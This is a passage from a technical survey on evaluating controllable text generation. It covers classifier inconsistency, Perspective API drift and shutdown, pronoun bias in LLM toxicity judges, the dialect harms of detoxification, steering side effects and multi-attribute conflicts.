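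Each system ran with its original settings on up to four sets of prompts, three times with different random seeds. Three classifiers then judged every text, and the score was the average of their accuracy figures. The choice of classifier could change which system scored higher. On sentiment, GeDi beat a system called Prior CTG according to two of the classifiers (95.0% to 92.8% and 97.6% to 92.8%) but lost according to the third (81.0% to 92.3%).

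For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with published ones on the same prompts:

| System | Attribute | Published accuracy | Accuracy in the shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG | topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts | sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup | sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT | sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
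| CAT-PAW | sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW | topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five scores fell and three rose. The correlation between the two columns is 0.31, which is not statistically significant with eight pairs. Someone choosing a system by its published score would have learned little about its performance here.

DExperts averaged between 50.3% and 50.5% over all the prompts on all three classifiers. Half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a system that ignored the request would also score about 50%. Another system, Multi CTG, produced the requested combination of sentiment and topic 12.5% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among eight combinations. Control probably had no effect in either case, perhaps because of a fault in the setup. DExperts has worked for other researchers, including in the multilingual toxicity tests that compared it with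 Goodtriever. Without the DExperts pair, the correlation rises to about 0.74, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from that one system.

The shared test was also easier for some systems than for others. PPLM and CAT-PAW had no matching labels for three of the four topics, so their topic scores come only from science and technology, the easiest topic for all systems.

When a request has two parts, papers usually average the accuracies for the two parts. Prior CTG had the right sentiment in 85.5% of texts and the right topic in 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but only 53.9% of its texts had both. A developer who wants replies that are both polite and formal needs to know how often a reply meets both requirements.

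The other finding concerns perplexity, which makes text with rare words look bad even when it reads well. Lorandi and Belz preferred a measure called SLOR, which corrects for how common each word is. For a text S of |S| tokens, with p(S) its probability under a language model and p_u(S) the product of its tokens' overall frequencies:

SLOR = (log p(S) − log p_u(S)) / |S|

On sentiment, Llama 2 had a much worse perplexity than BOLT (1,481 versus 17) when its prompt included examples. Their SLOR scores, where higher is better, were close, at 12.6 and 13.2. Perplexity can therefore be misleading when a comparison includes chat models.

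Lorandi and Belz did not test toxicity, politeness or formality, and had no people judge the texts. Their figures therefore don't measure how well these systems control style, and can't show whether the old or the new scores are closer to human judgment. For style too, scores from papers with different prompts and classifiers are probably not comparable, and a ranking based on one classifier may change with another. The comparison with chat models is dated, but Llama 2 already reached 90.7% on sentiment with a plain instruction, within two points of the best specialized system.

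### The drift and closure of Perspective API

Toxicity research seemed to avoid the problem of incompatible classifiers because almost everyone used Perspective API. The service opened in 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, 18 of which were critiques. Of the others, 83 used it as a baseline for toxicity or hate speech detectors, 61 scored the output of language models, 50 measured online discussion and 29 filtered training data.

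But Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded insults change. It did not number the versions, and it announced changes only in an online group, where Jigsaw said it could not cover every update. Two researchers could therefore submit the same text a year apart and get different scores without knowing why.

Pozzobon and three colleagues measured the effect by rescoring old texts. GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.75 when RealToxicityPrompts came out, but the same continuations later scored 0.62. A researcher who compared a new method's 0.62 with the published 0.75 would have reported a 17% reduction in toxicity that came entirely from the scorer. Hartmann and colleagues report that the prompts' labels also changed, with about 10,000 prompts going from toxic to non-toxic and 232 going the other way, a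 net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic.

Rescoring also changed the rankings on HELM, a public benchmark for language models. HELM had scored 37 models at different times over about six months. When the researchers rescored all the texts on the same date, one OpenAI model moved from 34th place to 23rd, because an outdated score had made it look more toxic than its rivals. Pozzobon recommends that researchers publish their models' texts along with the scores and the scoring date, so that others can rescore everything together.

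Other limitations lay in the scores themselves. Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention, so an insult in the third paragraph of a long answer had no effect. Jigsaw also normalized the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in such a collection, or odds of 4 to 1. In a collection like Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic, the odds would be:

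4 · (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 0.35

That is a probability of about 26%, so a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that a text is probably toxic in ordinary use. The standard measure, toxicity probability, still counts such a text as toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues also collected evidence of errors outside the service's intended use. Perspective's best F1 score was 0.33 against human labels of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the English equivalent 0.97. Outsiders could measure these gaps but couldn't explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the data or what instructions they had.

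Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and will close the service on December 31, 2026, without direct help for users moving to another tool. To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. The scores give future classifiers a fixed baseline, but they don't cover new text. To compare a method developed in 2027 fairly with older ones, researchers will have to run a different scorer on the outputs of both, which they can do only if the older outputs are public.

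Replacements for Perspective have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it offers its latest model under an unchanging name, so the model can change without notice. Open models such as Llama Guard take a definition of harmful content from the prompt, so their results depend on how that definition is worded. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and fixed versions.

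### Language models as toxicity judges

Many researchers now use a large language model as the judge. On average, its ratings can be closer to people's than those of older classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, each of which 15 people had rated from 1 to 7. They tested each model with every combination of four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail. The judges' average ratings differed from the human average by 0.16 points. Those of two older classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, were 0.82 and 1.03 points too low.

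This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the classifiers. The researchers rescaled scores from a 0-to-1 range to a 1-to-7 range, but Perspective estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, not how toxic they find it. The sentences also came from another language model and had no surrounding conversation.

The judge's setup changed the results, and the choice of model made the most difference. On a scale from −3 to 3, toxicity ratings were 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because 0 suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average error from 0.21 points to 0.12. Two studies with different judges are therefore no more comparable than two that use different versions of Perspective, unless both report the exact model, prompt and scale.

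Judges' errors can also lean in one direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 900 texts written by language models and found 87.6% agreement. Among the disagreements, the judge called 58 harmless texts hateful and missed 19 hateful ones. Together, these errors raise the measured rate of hate speech by about 4 percentage points. If a model rarely writes anything hateful, false alarms could make up most of its measured rate.

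Yue found a more specific bias in comments from Civil Comments. The table gives the share of non-toxic comments that each judge called toxic, where "you" includes forms such as "your":

| Judge | Comments without "you" | Comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

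Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet flagged 22% and 27% of all comments as toxic, while a majority of raters flagged only 7.6%, so some of the difference comes from the models' lower threshold. Yue also tested seven language models that were limited to flagging as many comments as the raters' majority had flagged. Each model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as non-toxic comments with none.

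The word "you" itself seems to make Haiku more likely to call a comment toxic, though comments that address someone may also be ruder in ways the raters missed. The pattern held for comments of similar length, and for comments in which no rater had found anything wrong, where Haiku's rate rose from 8.3% to 42.9%. The strongest evidence comes from editing the comments. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Across 1,500 clearly non-toxic replies deep in a discussion, changing "you" to "they" lowered Haiku's rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments that had no "you" raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%.

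One resulting distortion was a false finding that toxicity increases deeper in a discussion, where more comments address someone. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made this distortion larger, and so did giving it more time to reason.

### Why agreement with people can hide a bias

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring its agreement with human labels, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

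κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a researcher checks an invented judge on 1,000 comments, of which only 100 contain "you":

| Comments | Toxic and flagged | Toxic but missed | Non-toxic but flagged | Non-toxic and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "you" | 81 | 9 | 16 | 794 |
| With "you" | 9 | 1 | 27 | 63 |

The judge agrees with people on 94.7% of the comments, and κ is 0.74, which many researchers would accept. But the judge wrongly flags 30% of non-toxic comments that contain "you", compared with 2% of those that don't. Few of the comments checked contain the word, so these errors have little effect on the overall agreement.

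The same judge now scores two systems that write nothing toxic, a blunt one that uses "you" in 10% of its replies and a courteous one that uses it in 80%. Measured toxicity is 4.8% for the blunt system (0.1 · 30% + 0.9 · 2%) and 24.4% for the courteous one. High agreement in the check did not prevent this gap, because the judge's error rate depends on the use of "you", which differs between the systems.

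Yue proves a general version of this point. In the human labels, toxicity in the news comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. A judge that flags the same number of comments and agrees with those labels at κ = 0.9 could still produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65, depending on which comments it mislabels.

Checking agreement with human raters would have given some warning, since the language models' κ ranged from 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. But agreement would have been a poor way to choose among the models. When all seven models flagged as many comments as the raters did, the two that agreed best with people also had the largest distortions.

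Yue did not test how this affects politeness control, so what follows is inference. Polite English often addresses the reader, as in "thank you for your patience" or "could you send me the date?" If a judge treats such wording as a sign of toxicity, a method that makes replies more polite could seem to make them more toxic. A method that removes toxicity could also improve its score by making replies impersonal, such as "the figures will be ready on Thursday" instead of "I will send you the figures on Thursday".

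The effect may be small for chatbots. In a collection of human-chatbot conversations, where most harmless turns contain "you", Haiku flagged harmless turns with the word no more often than those without it (a difference of −0.2 points). It did flag turns with three or more such words more often than turns with none. A developer can check for the problem by changing the pronouns in a sample of replies and scoring both versions.

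### Judging formality and politeness

Formality classifiers that do well in ordinary tests may still be poor at comparing systems. In *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), the best classifier had F1 scores between 86 and 90 (out of 100) when it sorted human-written sentences in four languages into formal and informal. But in the 23 earlier papers the study reviewed, this kind of classifier failed to pick the system that people preferred for style 59% of the time. Only about half of those papers had people rate style, so the figure rests on roughly a dozen comparisons.

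The likely reason is that human-written test sentences tend to be clearly formal or clearly informal, while the systems' rewrites are mostly close to neutral, where the classifiers do worst. In Portuguese, French and Italian, the classifier was also biased towards labelling sentences "formal".

A yes-or-no label also ignores how formal a text is. On the usual scale from −3 to 3, a perfect classifier with its threshold at 0 would score a system at 100% accuracy if every sentence had a formality of 0.2. It would score a second system at 50% if half its sentences were at 2.0 and half at −0.2, although that system's average formality would be higher, at 0.9. Briakou and colleagues therefore recommend models that predict a degree of formality. The best of these had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.67 for English, 0.72 for Portuguese, 0.61 for Italian and 0.59 for French, which is useful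 for comparing systems but too imprecise for judging single sentences.

Measures of meaning can be even less reliable. The most common one for rewriting, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a rewrite shares with a human version. For single sentences, its correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.31 in English and zero in Italian. A simpler measure, chrF, which compares short sequences of letters in the rewrite with those in the original sentence, reached 0.59 to 0.75. PINC instead gives higher scores to rewrites that change more words, but Rao and Tetreault found that people tended to rank systems with higher PINC scores worse.

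Politeness judges seem to recognize polite words better than polite intentions. In *T-FIX* (2025), a language model rated how well statements about a text's politeness matched experts' criteria. It did well with "please" and "thank you" but gave too much credit to phrases such as "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which the experts did not always consider polite. A control method can therefore easily score well by adding such phrases. *DLM-SWAI*'s measured politeness kept rising even as its text degenerated into repeated courtesies.

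The reverse problem is criticism softened so much that it becomes a hint. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a judge that sorts remarks by politeness strategy. The judge matched the researchers on 91% of 43 rewritten remarks, but this test included only remarks on which both researchers had agreed. It was right on 70% of 135 pieces of feedback from another study, where it recognized all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 hints.

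This was partly because the judge saw only the text, while the people who labelled the feedback also knew what the speaker really thought. If someone says "It was interesting" about a recital they privately rated 0 out of 3, they are politely avoiding criticism, but no judge, however capable, can tell that from the words alone. A test of polite refusals or tactful feedback should therefore give the judge the facts behind each reply as well as its wording.

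## What control costs in fluency, coverage and other attributes

Control methods change the probabilities of words, and most words carry more than one attribute. "Ain't" is informal, but it also belongs to the grammar of African American English. "Gay" is common in toxic comments, yet most comments that mention gay people are harmless. "Could you possibly" makes a request more polite, but also longer and less direct. Making such words more or less likely also changes dialect, topic and meaning.

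Stronger control magnifies these changes. In the earlier example of faulty labels, a biased classifier made harmless mentions of gay people about 16% rarer relative to other harmless text, a ratio of 0.84. If a method raises such a classifier's estimate to a power ω, the ratio becomes 0.84^ω, which is about 0.42 at ω = 5 and 0.18 at ω = 10.

### What detoxification removed from a 2021 model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured these side effects on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web text. They tried three methods. The first, a training filter, removed every document that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of documents remained. The second, an output filter, sampled up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate toxicity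 classifier, trained on Civil Comments, scored below 0.01. If none qualified, it returned the lowest-scoring one. The third was PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations during generation.

The table shows toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
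| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The researchers then asked people whether each continuation added toxicity to its prompt, with at least three raters per text. Average human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, raters judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless.

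This can happen even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 toxic texts and 9 harmless ones. If control leaves only 5 toxic texts, the classifier flags 4 of them and about 10 harmless ones, so most of the flagged texts are false alarms. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, many false alarms involved identity terms. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further could therefore remove such mentions without making the text less toxic.

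Raters found the controlled text comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt about as often as the uncontrolled model's, with differences of at most 1, 4 and 1 percentage points respectively. But the strictest training filter made the model worse at predicting human writing, raising perplexity from about 10 to 12 on the web documents least likely to be toxic and from about 14 to 34 on those most likely to be toxic. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

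The filter is meant to make the model somewhat worse at predicting toxic text, but it also made it worse at predicting harmless text, and the effect was larger for some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well. Afterwards it was worse at both, with a larger drop for women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict and showed the largest drop. The drop was also larger for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans, which the model already predicted better.

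Automatic scores were also misleading about dialect. After filtering, the automatic toxicity probability was 0.22 for prompts in African American English and 0.14 for the others. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts per group.

Welbl and colleagues also warn that a small rise in perplexity doesn't rule out bias. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the average negative log probability per token by at most:

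−ln(ε) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a filter accepts 10% of texts about women and all other texts. Texts about women become up to ten times rarer, but for a 50-token text the limit is ln(10) / 50 = 0.046, so perplexity rises by less than 5%.

### African American English under stronger control

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem with four methods of detoxifying GPT-2 Medium: finetuning on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. To separate dialect from topic, they compared tweets in African American English with equivalents in white-aligned English, their term for the English typical of white Americans.

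PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without control, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. Under strong control with GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. These figures measure how poorly the model predicts people's tweets, not the quality of its own writing.

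Control did make the model's own writing worse, however. Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations with those of uncontrolled GPT-2, using 50 prompts per dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower for prompts in African American English, and the controlled continuations tended to change the subject. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with the others. Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to biased toxicity labels, though some of the overall loss in quality probably came from applying methods trained on news comments to tweets.

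### Dialect in newer models

Both experiments used small models without instruction tuning, but work from 2025 and 2026 finds that larger, instruction-tuned models still favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the full test, all six favoured standard English, most strongly with constructions such as "ain't nobody". Adding a steering vector for the dialect shifted the preference about twice as much as the best alternative, which suggests that the models have learned the dialect but don't favour it.

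Data filtering and preference training could both contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes evidence that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, where it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections. Preference training often relies on reward models, which score candidate answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on text in this dialect, and often scored it below equivalent text in mainstream English.

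None of this isolates toxicity control as the cause, and one result suggests that safeguards may have the opposite effect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with a version without safeguards. Given prompts in African American English, the version without safeguards wrote explanations that scored 11% higher on a measure of reading ease. The study concludes that safeguards may reduce a model's tendency to simplify its answers for speakers of the dialect, although the version without safeguards might write more plainly for everyone.

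### How one style changes another

Instructions have side effects too. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer in one of 12 styles. A judge compared each answer with one written without a style instruction and chose the one that showed a given style more strongly. A figure below 50% means that the instruction weakened the style:

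| Instruction | Model | Requested first style | Other style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Qwen3 | polite, 70% | efficient, 44% |
| Polite and efficient | Qwen3 | polite, 98% | efficient, 64% |
| Concise | Llama 3 | concise, 81% | expert, 28% |
| Concise and expert | Llama 3 | concise, 48% | expert, 71% |

Asking for politeness and efficiency together improved both, but asking for expertise cancelled out concision. Expert answers may need more words. GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects in task-oriented conversations, so the problem may be smaller in some models. The judge was Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, and no people rated the answers.

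Steering vectors interact in similar ways. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards dozens of behaviours and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested interacted. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A shift between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variation.

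The effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry, and it explained at most 23% of the variation overall. Ong and colleagues made better predictions with a model of how a change spreads through the layers. For the side effects it ranked as largest, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 68% to 78% of the time.

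### Politeness with two other attributes

A developer may want several attributes at once. Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *COUNTERGEDI*, studied this with counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts. They used one GeDi model per attribute and multiplied the estimates:

p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a₁ … aₙ) ∝ p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x₁ … xₜ)^ωᵢ

Politeness alone had a weight ω of 1. In combinations of three, politeness and non-toxicity had weights of 0.3 each and an emotion had 0.4. Here is how a conflict can arise, with invented estimates:

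| Word | Polite | Angry | Factor for politeness alone | Factor for politeness and anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.9^0.3 · 0.1^0.4 = 0.39 |
| furious | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.2^0.3 · 0.9^0.4 = 0.59 |

Politeness alone favours "sorry", but the combination favours "furious" even though politeness is still part of the request. The real results show a similar pattern. A separate classifier scored politeness from 0 to 7 on three collections of hateful posts:

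| Requested attributes | CONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.91 | 5.24 | 5.14 |
| Politeness | 4.54 | 6.05 | 6.11 |
| Politeness, non-toxicity and joy | 4.13 | 5.79 | 5.68 |
| Politeness, non-toxicity and anger | 3.06 | 4.24 | 4.11 |

Politeness fell in every combination, including those with sadness or fear. Part of the drop could come from the lower weight on politeness, since Saha and colleagues did not test combinations with that weight kept at 1. But the lower weight can't explain why replies in the combinations with anger were less polite than those of the model with no control, so adding anger must itself have lowered politeness.

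Joy had the opposite effect on the other attributes. On CONAN, the joy score rose from 0.34 when requested alone to 0.49 in the combination, even though its weight fell from 1 to 0.4. The non-toxicity score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.74. Conflicting requests also seem to make text less fluent, since a grammatical acceptability classifier scored the joyful combination 0.79 to 0.85 across the three collections and the angry one 0.68 to 0.75.

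### Attempts to resolve the conflicts

Many methods combine attributes by adding the weighted log probabilities of several models. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, point out that this ignores overlap. If one model writes formally and another writes like a child, the second also pulls towards informality and weakens the first. Their method, Palette, multiplies each log probability by an extra coefficient:

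cᵢ = 1 + 1 / σ(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that attribute model i gives a token, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵖ). The coefficient is 3 for a token with a probability near 0 and about 2.37 for one near 1, so a token is penalized slightly more if any of the models gives it a low probability. The method also adds a small term for the probability that each model gives to all other tokens.

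To create a conflict, the researchers combined a prompt for non-toxic, slightly negative film reviews with one for very positive reviews. With Llama 2 7B, Palette had a higher average positive sentiment score than simple addition (0.556 against 0.533) and lower perplexity (6.6 against 15.5). The main results for this test don't include toxicity, so they don't show whether control of toxicity weakened. In a separate toxicity test, Palette had a lower toxicity score than the best version of simple addition on Llama 2 (0.159 against 0.199) but did slightly worse on two other models.

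Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *C3TG*, correct conflicts after a first draft. C3TG writes the draft by combining Llama 2 models finetuned for different attributes. Classifiers then score it, and another Llama 2 model turns the scores into instructions for up to three stages of rewriting. The system tries to minimize this quantity:

E = Σᵢ αᵢ · |score of attribute i − its target| + Σⱼ βⱼ · |change in attribute j since the last draft|

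The second sum penalizes changes to attributes that the current rewrite isn't meant to affect. The researchers tested a conflicting request (fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0) and an overlapping one (romance and love, both at 0.7). Error is the average distance from the targets, and drift is the average change in all other attributes:

| Method | Conflict: error | Conflict: drift | Overlap: error | Overlap: drift |
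|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding log probabilities | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| C3TG | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

C3TG reduced drift by more than a third compared with prompting but did not eliminate it. Without the penalty, its accuracy on a collection of short stories fell from 90.4% to 78.5%. Even with the penalty, C3TG was only about a point more accurate there than prompting (89.5%), and it required repeated rewriting. Li and colleagues don't describe a separate set of classifiers for the final scores, so some of C3TG's gain may come from fitting the same classifiers that guided the rewriting.

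### How to read a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve shows one method's results at several control strengths, usually with control accuracy on one axis and perplexity on the other. These invented methods have curves that cross:

| Control accuracy | Perplexity of method A | Perplexity of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 18 |
| 75% | 20 | 22 |
| 90% | 45 | 30 |

A is more fluent up to 75% accuracy, and B is more fluent at 90%, so a paper that reported only one row could make either method look better. If it reported A at 75% and B at 90%, neither method would be better on both accuracy and fluency, and readers could not tell how fluent B is at 75%. One method is clearly better than another only if it scores higher on one measure and at least as high on the other, and it is better in general only if this holds along the whole curve.

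Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods this way, using up to 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. These are three of their results for the 2-billion-parameter model, where a language model judge scored each quality from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
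| Difference-of-averages vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR, a learned vector | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Prompting is better than the difference-of-averages vector on all three measures. A-PSR, which varies its strength from token to token, expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but does more damage, so the choice between them depends on how much a developer values a stronger effect relative to less damage. Across eleven kinds of side effect, no activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage overall. The advantage of steering is that a developer can turn up its strength, while a fixed prompt gives only one combination of effect and damage.

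Leaving out one measure can reverse a conclusion about which method works better. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering vectors slightly outscored prompting on personality traits. But across all the study's categories, steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text.

Averages can also hide a decline in quality that affects only a few users. Suppose 95% of the tokens in a test are standard English and 5% are African American English, and control raises perplexity from 20 to 22 on the standard English and from 60 to 240 on the African American English. Overall perplexity rises only from about 21 to 25, because it averages log probabilities over all tokens. The fourfold rise would be visible only if each dialect had its own curve.

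## Control on new domains, languages and attribute descriptions

A control method can work well on the kind of text its developers used and fail on other text. Suppose a developer builds a politeness control from English requests on Wikipedia, each labelled "polite" or "impolite". Four things can change when people use it:

| What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Topic or site | The system answers a bank's customers. |
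| Kind of prompt | A user asks for an argument between two neighbours. |
| Language | The system has to reply in Korean. |
| Attribute value or description | A user asks for a reply that is "warm but brief". |

Several of these often change at once, which makes it hard to find the cause of a failure.

### Why an accurate classifier can fail on new prompts

Zheng and colleagues argue that new prompts are a built-in problem for filtering, where a system keeps only the answers that a classifier accepts. They assume that the probability that a text is toxic, p(a | x), depends only on the text x. Training data and a chatbot's answers to a prompt c then differ only in which texts are common:

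training data: p_train(x) · p(a | x)

answers to c: p(x | c) · p(a | x)

Nobody knows p(a | x) exactly, so the developer trains a classifier q(a | x) to approximate it. Training minimizes the average loss on the training texts:

R_train = average of −log q(a | x), with x drawn from p_train(x)

The filter, however, has to judge answers to c, so its success depends on a different average:

R_c = average of −log q(a | x), with x drawn from p(x | c)

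A perfect classifier would minimize both R_train and R_c, but a real one can have a low R_train and a high R_c because training corrects its mistakes only on texts like those in the training data. The user chooses c, so the developer can't know in advance which texts the classifier will be used on.

A toxicity classifier can fail on new text if it relies on features that go with toxicity only in its training data. Suppose 90% of toxic comments on a forum contain spelling mistakes, compared with 10% of harmless ones. A classifier that labels a comment toxic whenever it contains a spelling mistake is 90% accurate on that forum. Now suppose the same classifier filters the answers of a chatbot that spells everything correctly, and 10% of those answers are toxic. It accepts every answer, so 10% of the filtered answers are toxic too.

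### Learning patterns that hold across datasets

The proposed remedy, invariant learning, is to train on several groups of text, called environments, and look for a single classifier that is optimal in each environment. A classifier that relies on spelling mistakes would not qualify if mistakes correlate with toxicity on Reddit but not in a newspaper's comments.

The exact condition is hard to enforce, so practical methods approximate it with a penalty. V-REx, one of the three methods in the study, penalizes differences in loss between environments:

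Σₑ Rₑ + β · variance of the Rₑ

Here Rₑ is the loss in environment e, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With invented losses, the choice between two classifiers could look like this:

| Classifier relies on | Loss on Reddit | Loss in newspaper comments | Total at β = 0 | Total at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Insults | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

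Ordinary training (β = 0) prefers the first classifier, and the penalty reverses the choice.

A developer with a single dataset has to divide it into environments. Zheng and colleagues tried grouping comments by date and by the number of identity groups they mention. They also proposed EVIAN, a method that first destroys the meaningful part of each text, for example by scrambling the word order or keeping only metadata. A model that predicts toxicity from what remains must be using unreliable clues. EVIAN then groups comments by this model's predictions, so each environment contains comments with similar clues.

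### Large shifts, small gains

Zheng and colleagues first tested the remedy on a shift they created by having GPT-3 insert grammatical mistakes into toxic comments for training and into non-toxic comments for testing. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because it had learned to associate mistakes with toxicity. The strongest penalty raised accuracy only to 16%, even though the environments were based on the number of mistakes, the feature that misled the classifier.

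For a more realistic test, they trained classifiers on Civil Comments and applied them to text that GPT-3 had written from two sets of prompts. One set came from RealToxicityPrompts. The other used a template that asked for a controversial or hateful remark by a member of some profession during a heated conversation. Human raters labelled about 500 texts from each set. These results come from the version of the test in which the researchers used labelled samples of the new text to choose β:

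| Classifier | RealToxicityPrompts: loss | RealToxicityPrompts: F1 | Template: loss | Template: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| V-REx, grouped by identity mentions | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| V-REx, grouped by EVIAN on metadata | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The researchers found a significant improvement only for the template prompts, where EVIAN lowered the loss from 1.02 to 0.69. Even this result is weak, because a classifier that gave every text a 50% chance of being toxic would have the same loss (ln 2, or about 0.69). Ordinary training did worse than this classifier on the template prompts and only slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts.

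Without samples of the new text, no combination of method and grouping was significantly better than ordinary training. The methods therefore needed labelled examples of the new text, which the developer is assumed not to have. The experiments also tested only the classifiers and did not measure the toxicity of filtered answers.

The shift also affects scoring. Perspective API agreed less with the human raters on the template texts (Cohen's kappa of 0.15) than on RealToxicityPrompts (0.36), so a test that used it to score unusual prompts could easily miss a failure of control.

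### Toxicity on other platforms

The invariance argument assumes that the same text would get the same label in every dataset, but this is often false. Surana took a classifier trained on Civil Comments and tested it, without further training, on 1,924 social media posts from HateXplain. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, fell from 0.940 on Civil Comments to 0.564 on HateXplain (guessing would give 0.5).

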